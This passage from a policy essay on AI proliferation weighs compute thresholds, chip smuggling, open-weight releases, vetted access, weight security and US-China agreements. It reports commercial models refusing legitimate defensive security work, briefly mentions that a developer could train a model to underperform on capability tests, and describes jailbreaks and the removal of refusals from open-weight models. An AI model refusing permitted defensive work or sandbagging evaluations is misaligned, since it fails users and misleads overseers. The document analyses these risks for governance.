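If governments kept lowering the threshold until it reached 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a company with 570 chips would cross it in about six days, so the law would cover a great deal of ordinary work. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) favours strict limits on training but concludes that they would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. His plan therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient, which would require tracking researchers as well as chips.

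Toner compares this trend to a bomb that needs less and less uranium. If the bomb needed 25 kilograms at first and the amount fell threefold each year, it would need about 300 grams after four years and less than half a gram after ten. Inspectors would eventually have to search private property, including gardens.

### Developers can improve a model after the main run

A compute threshold works best if the main training run largely determines what a model can do. That was not the case for GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2. All its gains came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.2 produced working attacks on 29 of the 869 tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark, with two hours per task, and GLM-5.3 did so on 105. Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". If the developer could not predict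 the jump, a regulator who knew only the total compute would have had little chance of doing so.

Some strong models never reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then gave R1 its reasoning ability through post-training.

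A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work for longer. When Z.ai allowed six hours per task instead of two, GLM-5.3 went from 105 successes to 130, and Kimi K3 went from 36 to 70. The extra time helped GLM-5.3 far less than the extra training had. Longer work also keeps chips occupied. Barnett points out that if a dangerous result takes a lot of computing at the time of use, only large clusters that inspectors already watch may be able to produce it.

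Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, warned of much of this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Small models were already beating much larger ones, and the thresholds ignored improvements made when a model is used. R1 and GLM-5.3 have since supported this argument. But the companies with the most compute have tended to reach new abilities first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with hacking in April 2026. Training compute is therefore still a fair guide to who will get a dangerous ability first, though it is a poor one to who will have it a year later.

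Regulators can respond by testing what models do. European law already lets the Commission treat a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. Testing helps with companies that submit to it, but not with someone who improves a downloaded model at home. Matching Z.ai's gains at home, however, would take far more skill and computing power than removing a model's safeguards.

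### Some harms need only a small model

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimates how much computing several existing kinds of crime and manipulation would need if AI did the work. The cases include fraudulent emails to a company of 1,000 people, phone scams with cloned voices, 100,000 fake nude images, and a network of fake accounts on the scale of one from the Brexit referendum. Puri assumes models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Most of the campaigns could run on one older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer. Ten of the older chips, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide more computing than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns.

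Puri then asks whether lower limits on compute could stop such campaigns, and compares them with ordinary work:

| Ordinary job | Computing needed |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13–10^14 FLOP |
| Screening a day of email for a 1,000-person company | 10^14–10^15 FLOP |
| Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car | 10^16–10^17 FLOP |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17–10^18 FLOP |
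| Training a system that recommends products | 10^18–10^19 FLOP |

Puri reports that each of these legitimate jobs needs more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, which looks too strong. Writing 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a small model of 2 billion weights would take about 10^16 operations, more than the call centre or the email filter. Puri's argument still holds, because it only requires that the computing needs of harmful and legitimate uses overlap. One modern chip could write all those posts in under a minute, so any limit low enough to prevent this would also stop a biologist from studying proteins.

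This evidence has two limits. Puri did not test whether models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully, and the campaigns are far less harmful than a pandemic or a long blackout. Puri accepts that compute controls can still restrain attacks whose harm grows with their size, but notes that 65,000 posts may be enough to matter in a referendum.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) use military examples to dispute the belief that danger to national security rises with the compute used to train large language models. They note that Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also describe a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

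These examples show that a useful weapon can contain very little AI computing. They are weaker evidence about small actors, because an army that can recognise a destroyer also needs a weapon to fire at it. A specialised model matters most to a small actor when AI is the part it lacks, which is often not the case for drones and missiles.

Gupta and Reddie's political argument may be the stronger one. American rules count chips without defining the harm they are meant to prevent, so nobody has to show that changing them is safe. When the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would withdraw worldwide chip quotas, it cited the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss which weapons the quotas had been holding back. The reversals of 2026 fit this pattern, though governments also bargain over well-defined rules.

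One remedy is to set lower compute thresholds for dangerous fields. President Biden's revoked order did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which developers had to report above 10^23 FLOP, compared with 10^26 for other models. Gupta and Reddie would replace compute thresholds with regularly updated tests of what a system can do. Such tests need expert staff, and Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

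### Training can be spread over many sites

Inspectors can find a large training run because thousands of chips usually sit in one place. If many small sites could train a model together over the internet, none of them would stand out.

The main obstacle to training a model over the internet is communication between sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take 5,000 years to train over home connections by the simplest method, because the sites would have to exchange results after every step. Newer methods let each site work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, with a small loss of quality that grows with the number of sites. Splitting the work among eight sites has about the same effect as having a third less compute, and splitting it among 10,000 might require six times as much compute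 for the same result.

By December 2025 the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest models took. The computing power used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Cruz's *Orion-100B* has since described an early run that trained a 100-billion-weight model on chips around the world, at roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. A model of that size would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

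However, a network can pass a fixed threshold without catching up with the frontier. The most powerful active network that Epoch AI found was running at 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, it would pass 10^25 operations in a little over four months. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was once fast enough to do it in about 50 days.

A terrorist group would find this route awkward, because it would have to recruit hundreds of strangers without any of them asking what the model was for. The more realistic danger is that open networks publish capable models that no regulator has examined, or that a company divides its training to stay under a limit. For example, a Chinese company could rent chips from eight data centres, each just below the 570-chip limit in the American rule of November 2026. Unless officials counted the eight as one, the company could reach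 10^25 FLOP in about three months, even with the efficiency lost by splitting the work.

Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory of clusters they don't monitor, lower the permitted size of those clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or give the job to intelligence agencies. The first two measures would bring more ordinary users under inspection, and Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

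### Smuggled chips

Export controls also fail when chips reach prohibited buyers. In the best-known estimate, a 2025 CNAS paper called *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for three clusters that could each reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. With a range this wide, officials don't know how well their controls are working. The estimate is also old, and since January 2026 Chinese companies have had a better chance of getting some of these chips legally.

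On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*. The testimony makes it harder to argue that smuggling doesn't happen, but it doesn't help to estimate how much there is.

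The usual response is to track chips better, perhaps by designing new ones that work only if they report their location. Older chips are harder to track. Barnett warns that smuggled chips leave no formal records for investigators to follow, and recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases so that they rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would cost researchers and small companies some privacy and independence.

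Most small actors do not need smuggled chips, so smuggling affects them mainly when a company trains a model on smuggled chips and then publishes it.

### How the routes combine

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) identifies five ways around compute controls. Small models fall below the thresholds, and developers don't report hidden models. Augmented models gain abilities after training. Decentralised training leaves no single large site to inspect, and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

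The routes reinforce each other. A small model is easier to hide, and other people can augment an open-weight model. Kembery also suggests a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help researchers find more efficient algorithms, so that others need less computing power to follow. That would speed up the decay in the first table, though Kembery cautions that models below a certain size might stop improving.

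The open-weight route matters most for small actors. Barnett estimates that the weights of the best open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Controlling such a model would mean monitoring every cluster able to run it, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Even if a developer keeps a dangerous model private and later agrees to delete it, nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

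### How much delay the controls buy

Supporters of compute controls can accept all of this and reply that the purpose of the controls is delay. Toner accepts a modest version of that argument, as long as people use the time to prepare.

The decay formula gives a rough idea of what restricting a developer's compute can achieve. If a follower has n times less compute than the leader, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the follower is behind by:

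log n ÷ log r years

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind at a threefold annual rate, 15 months at sixfold and one year at tenfold. This assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader's model or learn from its answers.

Actual delays have been shorter. About five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues found that an open-weight model had similar strengths. Chip controls probably caused only part of that gap, since Anthropic was also restricting access to its model and keeping its methods secret. Five months is enough for most companies to install an existing fix, which took the median company 43 days in 2025. But it is less than half the time the new American rules on DNA orders will take to come fully into force.

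The delay would be much longer if small actors had to train their own models. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. It would take about six years at the threefold rate, or three at the tenfold rate, before eight chips could match one of those runs in a year of work, and few amateurs would have the skill to do it. Chip controls can therefore add years of delay for a small actor who has to train a model from scratch, but whether anyone has to do that depends on what the large developers do with their weights.

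## Can the release and copying of models be controlled instead?

The alternative to controlling chips is to control who may use AI models, who can copy their weights and whether developers publish them. A company can do this fairly well for its own models, but the protection lasts only until another developer publishes a model with the same abilities.

### What developers lose when they publish weights

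In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, from all users worldwide at short notice. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to get a licence before letting any foreigner use them, and the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?*. An order couldn't withdraw Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in the same way, because people have downloaded the model and every saved copy will keep working. Its model card showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, although one user can account for many of them.

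A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to correct mistakes. When someone finds a way round a closed model's safeguards, the company can repair them for all its customers at once. If the weights are public, a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it, which an attacker won't do. AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. The effects of refusal training do come with the weights, but users can remove them. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

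A developer can therefore act on what it knows about an open-weight model's risks only until it publishes the weights. If it underestimates those risks, attackers can keep using the model for as long as it is useful to them, whereas with a closed model the developer could still limit the damage later.

### Vetted access

A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's developer or a criminal, so some companies also ask who the customer is. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its best models for exploiting software flaws, according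 to the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

To get such a model, a small actor would have to pose as a suitable organisation, join one or get in through someone else's account. The people who reached Mythos without permission in April showed that this is possible, but it is harder than opening an ordinary account. Restricting access also makes the company less dependent on refusals, which often fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

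Vetting can exclude defenders. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face's staff turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help. Cornelißen mentions a volunteer maintainer of free software whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in that software. A company like Hugging Face could get approval in advance, but the volunteer, or a hospital with one technician, may not know they need it until an attack has begun.

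### Keeping the weights from thieves

Vetted access is useful only while the weights stay secret, since anyone could use them if a thief posted them online. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, identifies 38 ways to steal weights. It recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them.

Companies can also slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave their systems, because model files are so large. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at non-state attackers, including such limits on the systems that hold its weights. The full weights of GLM-5.3, for example, take up 1,508 gigabytes. A thief could copy a model of that size in about four hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 17 days at one megabyte a second,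 which gives staff much longer to notice. A heavily compressed copy of 217 gigabytes would still take two and a half days at the slower speed, and would work less well.

Giving trusted outsiders a model's weights is riskier than letting them use the model through a service. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

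A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the suggestion is unproven. If it is correct, a rival used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to build and publish a strong model even though both companies kept their weights secure.

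### Two tests of GLM-5.2

Before releasing a model, open-weight developers can train it to refuse harmful requests. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, was one of two groups that tested how well Z.ai had done this. It gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and a set of biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

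CAISI, the American government's testing centre, called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed". The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

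The two hacking results are consistent if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to what users say they intend. That would stop a careless attacker, but it would also give attackers an obvious reason not to mention their purpose. On biology, the groups may have asked different questions.

Both groups tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Better refusals would mostly restrain people who lack the skill to remove them or who use the model through a hosting company.

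### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, so only the speed of its progress was a surprise.

During the delay, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in settings that Z.ai controlled. The company also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai argued that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

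Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The licence requires companies to undergo a safety review by Z.ai only if they sell access to the model and have revenue above $10 billion a year. This might make a large cloud company more careful, but it doesn't apply to small hosting companies, and a criminal would ignore it. Z.ai had published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, the day before, under a standard licence with no such condition.

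Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved, and considers it more significant that a company known for fast releases delayed one at all. Any flaws the partners fixed in that time will stay fixed, but the improved refusals were less durable. A month after release, Fasano and colleagues could get round them in most of their tests. Two weeks was also only about a third of the time the median company took to fix a critical flaw in 2025, whereas Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview had given its chosen defenders more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

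### Releasing models in tiers

Z.ai decided for itself how long its delay would last and when the model was safe enough. CFG proposes leaving less of that decision to developers. Under its plan, AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and test models for specific dangers, such as helping someone make a pathogen. A developer could open a model further only if it showed that the risks at that level of openness were acceptable. Developers could release weaker models straight to the public, but could offer the most dangerous ones only through a monitored service.

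The tests would have to cover the modified versions of a model that attackers could make, as well as the version its developer intends to release. OpenAI tried this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The copy remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

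Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable, because withholding it achieves little if attackers have something just as good. But small increases can add up. If ten releases each increase a dangerous ability by 10%, the last model is about 2.6 times as capable as the one before the first release. Regulators would therefore also need a fixed limit on the ability. Even then, they could test only the modifications they thought of and could afford, and further training can add a lot, as it did with GLM-5.3.

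Tiers also have to apply to every developer. CFG says that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no shared test to settle the question. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models leaves out open-weight models, even though those are the ones a government can't control after release.

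### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more lasting safeguard is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts, so that removing its refusals doesn't expose them. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

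This is the most promising safeguard for published weights, but it mainly protects against attackers with little money or expertise. Training on that much text would take one data-centre chip less than nine hours, so a well-funded group with trained biologists could go further than the researchers did. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. They were also tiny compared with GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

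Filtering is less suited to preventing hacking, because a model needs much the same skills to repair software as to attack it. If Z.ai had left out the training in finding flaws, GLM-5.3 might have been less dangerous, but it would also have been less useful to the defenders Z.ai said it wanted to help.

### Export controls on models

Governments can restrict a model's transfer abroad as well as its publication. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover published weights, so it would not have restricted the models small actors can download.

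The order to Anthropic in June 2026 went further by restricting the use of a running service. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the discovery of a way round the models' safeguards apparently prompted it. The government exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and foreign users got Fable back on 1 July with tighter safeguards. While Fable was unavailable, attackers couldn't use it, but neither could companies that relied on it, including those in allied countries. On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, a weaker model that no government could switch off.

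Woodward and Rogoyski compare such controls with America's attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the software, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Satellite navigation is another parallel. The United States kept the power to deny its GPS signal to others, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Similarly, if customers abroad fear losing American AI overnight, they have a reason to switch to open-weight models, whose use no company monitors.

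### What people gain from open weights

Independence is one of several good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. A business can build on a model knowing that nobody will change or retire it. AISI lists these advantages and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights. Open-weight models are usually cheaper. They also prevent a few companies from deciding who may use advanced AI, which matters if Amodei is right that powerful organisations are a greater danger than small groups.

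The benefits of open-weight models are hard to value. CFG found few studies of the economic benefits and relied on estimates for open science and open-source software instead.

Supporters also argue that publication adds less danger than it seems to. Cornelißen notes that anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. However, the commercial provider could refuse the request or close the account.

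Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had the staff to use GLM-5.2 during an attack, and few hospitals have such staff.

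Most of these benefits don't depend on releasing the models that are best at hacking. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to summarise records would lose little if such models stayed a year behind closed ones at building attacks. Security researchers and small software developers would lose more, unless vetted access to closed models became much easier to get.

### When one country restricts and another publishes

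In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They cited Airbnb and DoorDash among their examples and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

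These measures could make the government and power companies less dependent on Chinese suppliers. They would have almost no effect on small actors, who could still download the same files. New American open-weight models would give attackers more models to choose from, unless their developers tested and filtered them more carefully than Z.ai did.

A ban on publishing powerful models in the United States would also achieve little at present, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models. Suppose that seven developers each had a dangerous model and a 90% chance of withholding it. If they decided independently, the chance that all seven would withhold their models would be 48%. If each had a 99% chance of withholding, it would be 93%. When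 any one of several people can act alone, the least cautious of them decides for everyone, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the "unilateralist's curse".

A Chinese ban would restrict small actors much more. But President Xi Jinping has supported open weights, and the Stanford researcher Graham Webster says that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski think the Chinese government could change its position, for instance if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Any agreement between the two governments would have to bind every developer that could publish such a model.

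Without one, a developer that withholds its weights protects people only until the next comparable release. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, the best open-weight model for building attacks would probably have been Kimi K3, which was well behind it. Attackers would have had to wait for someone else to catch up, and Z.ai's progress since June suggests the wait could have been as short as a few months.

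## What can international rules do about actors who sign nothing?

Treaties bind governments, so they can restrain a small actor only by requiring governments to police the companies, chips and people in their territory. States already have duties of this kind for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but by December 2026 they had agreed on nothing comparable for AI. The United States and China were discussing how to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but the United States had kept chip exports out of the talks, and neither side had announced any limit on publishing model weights.

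### Why the laxest country matters most

An attacker can download a model made in one country and use it against victims in another, so the country with the weakest rules sets the level of protection for all the others. If nine countries forbid companies to publish the weights of models that are good at building cyberattacks and a tenth allows it, attackers everywhere can use the tenth country's models. Chan calls it "safety arbitrage" when people who want help with an attack look for the least restrictive system.

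This argument is strongest for published weights, because a developer that gives its model away has fewer sales to lose by ignoring American rules. It is weaker for goods that a company has to sell and deliver, such as DNA, because a foreign supplier that wants American customers may adopt American rules.

Attackers also live under some government, which may or may not pursue them. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw hacking and help with each other's investigations. Russia and China have not joined, and criminals whose own government ignores their crimes have little to fear from foreign police.

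A lax country matters less if none of its companies can make a dangerous model. Chan observes that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the best models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the supply. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese experts who replied to Chan, doubts that two countries would be enough, because AI is cheap to copy and already in commercial use everywhere. The decline in the computing needed for training supports his view. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 3,200 chips 90 days to train now would take about 40 chips the same 90 days in four years, and far more countries have a company with 40 chips than one with 3,200.

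Some governments are lax because they lack trained staff. Qi Haotian, another of the Chinese experts, points out that a fairly small malicious group can cause disproportionate disruption in such countries, and that the effects can cross borders. Helping these governments enforce their own laws may raise the lowest standard more easily than pressing them to sign a new agreement.

### Three precedents

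States have tried three ways of keeping terrible weapons from spreading, and only one of them was mainly about small actors.

| Precedent | What states must do | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Not help others get nuclear weapons; states without them must accept inspections | International inspectors measure and count nuclear material |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Never make biological weapons, and prevent anyone in their territory from making them | No inspections |
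| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors; guard related materials and borders | States report on their own laws |

The nuclear treaty aims at states, but Zheng argues that it also led to an effective system against terrorists. Governments guarded the materials tightly, controlled exports, took responsibility for companies and people in their jurisdiction, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. The system depends on uranium and plutonium being hard to make and possible to count. Inspectors aim to notice if about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium goes missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a check for missing material would not reveal the theft. Chips are easier to count than weights, which is one reason most proposals for AI treaties focus on chips.

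The Biological Weapons Convention covers small actors by requiring each member to prevent anyone in its territory from making biological weapons. Japan had been a member for eight years when Aum Shinrikyo began its biological programme in 1990, but Japanese police failed to find the programme. Inspections under the treaty might not have helped, because inspectors would have visited laboratories that Japan had declared, not a cult's buildings.

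The lack of inspections did matter for states. The Soviet Union joined the Convention and secretly kept its large weapons programme. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who also replied to Chan, sees the same difficulty with AI, because neither biological laboratories nor computers have the large, distinctive footprint that makes nuclear plants easier to watch.

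The closest precedent is Resolution 1540, which binds every member of the United Nations, including those that never signed the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Security Council adopted it after investigators exposed a Pakistani scientist's network that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. It covers someone who uses AI to make a biological weapon, but not someone who uses AI to attack a power grid with software. It requires controls on technology that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and that appears on a national control list, so a government could argue that it covers model weights the government has listed. The United States listed model weights in January 2025 but removed the listing in November 2026.

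The resolution was also adopted quickly, seven months after President George W. Bush asked for it in September 2003. The nuclear treaty took nearly two years to come into force after states began signing it. Speed matters for AI because new abilities spread within months. But the resolution provided for no inspectors or penalties, and states have carried it out unevenly. Some governments also objected that fifteen countries were making law for everyone else. Either the United States or China could veto a similar resolution on AI.

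### Shared safety guidelines

The least demanding proposal is a common set of safety guidelines. Chan suggests that the United States and China agree on which requests about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology AI models should refuse. If both countries' companies followed these guidelines, an attacker would gain less by switching from an American service to a Chinese one.

Outsiders can check much of this without anyone's permission. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 to measure how often it refused dangerous requests, and a Chinese institute could test an American service as a customer. Nobody outside a company can easily check how it treats suspicious accounts or what its unreleased models do.

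The guidelines would not restrain anyone who removes a downloaded model's refusals. Since two chips can run GLM-5.3, practically any cluster would escape.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a still looser arrangement, in which technical experts exchange ways of testing models and reducing risks, and neither side gives anything up in return. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each government does what it thinks wise whatever the other does. They give as an example the 2024 statement in which President Biden and President Xi both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

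Governments that act in parallel don't need inspectors, because neither side's restraint depends on the other's. But parallel action can't produce measures that a government would take only if its rival did too. Restricting open-weight models may be one such measure, since a country that does it alone loses business and gets little protection.

### Information on offenders, and hotlines

Chan also proposes a measure aimed more directly at attackers. American and Chinese agencies could tell each other about people who have tried to misuse AI, including what they asked for and who they might be. A group that divides its work between an American and a Chinese service might look harmless to each company but suspicious to someone who saw both sets of records.

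Neither government could verify that the other was sharing everything it knew. Each could check whether a particular warning was accurate, and false or useless warnings would soon damage trust. A greater problem is that a government is unlikely to report hackers who work for it or whom it tolerates, so the exchange would work best against people both governments want to catch. It would also miss attackers who run downloaded models privately.

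The United States and China have cooperated a little on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States welcomed China's decision to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, and both governments noted recent arrests, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). With that decision, China restricted its own companies partly to keep materials from criminals abroad. Drugs are a much easier case than AI, though, because drug makers need a steady supply of chemicals.

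A hotline could prevent a small group from starting a conflict between two nuclear powers, although it would not stop the group's original attack, whatever the size of its cluster. In Chan's example, a small group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. The two governments could use the hotline to compare evidence before either retaliated. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raises a related danger, that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A hotline could be worth a great deal for little cost, provided that the people answering it have the authority and technical knowledge to act.

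Views in the Brookings exchange differ on how much further to go, and the split does not follow national lines. Qi wants small, separate steps, such as parallel safeguards for chemistry and biology, and opposes broad limits on the spread of AI because they could hold back poorer countries. Zheng wants the two governments to agree "red lines" and build them into a wider system to stop AI's most dangerous abilities from spreading, but he also rejects a general denial of technology. O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough unless the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. He thinks the problem extends well beyond AI policy, and even suggests that China and Taiwan should find a settlement.

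### Joint limits on publishing weights

A more demanding agreement would ban companies from publishing the weights of models above an agreed level of danger, permanently or for a fixed time. This would affect small actors more than guidelines or hotlines would.

Suppose an American company's closed model reaches a dangerous new ability, and a Chinese company could publish a model with the same ability five months later. The two governments agree that nobody may publish such a model until a year after the ability first appears. But a company in a third country that has not joined the agreement is only nine months behind the American company.

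| Who follows the rule | Time before attackers can download the ability |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 months |
| United States and China | 9 months |
| All three countries | 12 months |

The third country still sets the limit, but the agreement between the other two nearly doubles the time available.

Breaking this rule would be easy to notice, because anyone could download the published weights and test them. Attackers could download them too, and no penalty would bring the copies back. A government could also let a company leak its weights and blame thieves. The two sides would need to agree on tests to run before publication, which means giving someone access to an unreleased model.

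The limit would not affect someone already running GLM-5.3 on two chips, so it would have to come before a dangerous ability spread.

American experts disagree about what talks with China on AI should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks they should aim for agreements that would probably place some limits on AI development in both countries. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines, including on use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander consider even that too ambitious for the next stage. They would keep restrictions on open-weight models out of the talks, because Chinese officials would see them as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry, but they would let the two sides work together on making such models safer. For example, joint research on leaving dangerous biology out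 of training data could help without forbidding anyone to publish models.

### A treaty that caps training and registers chips

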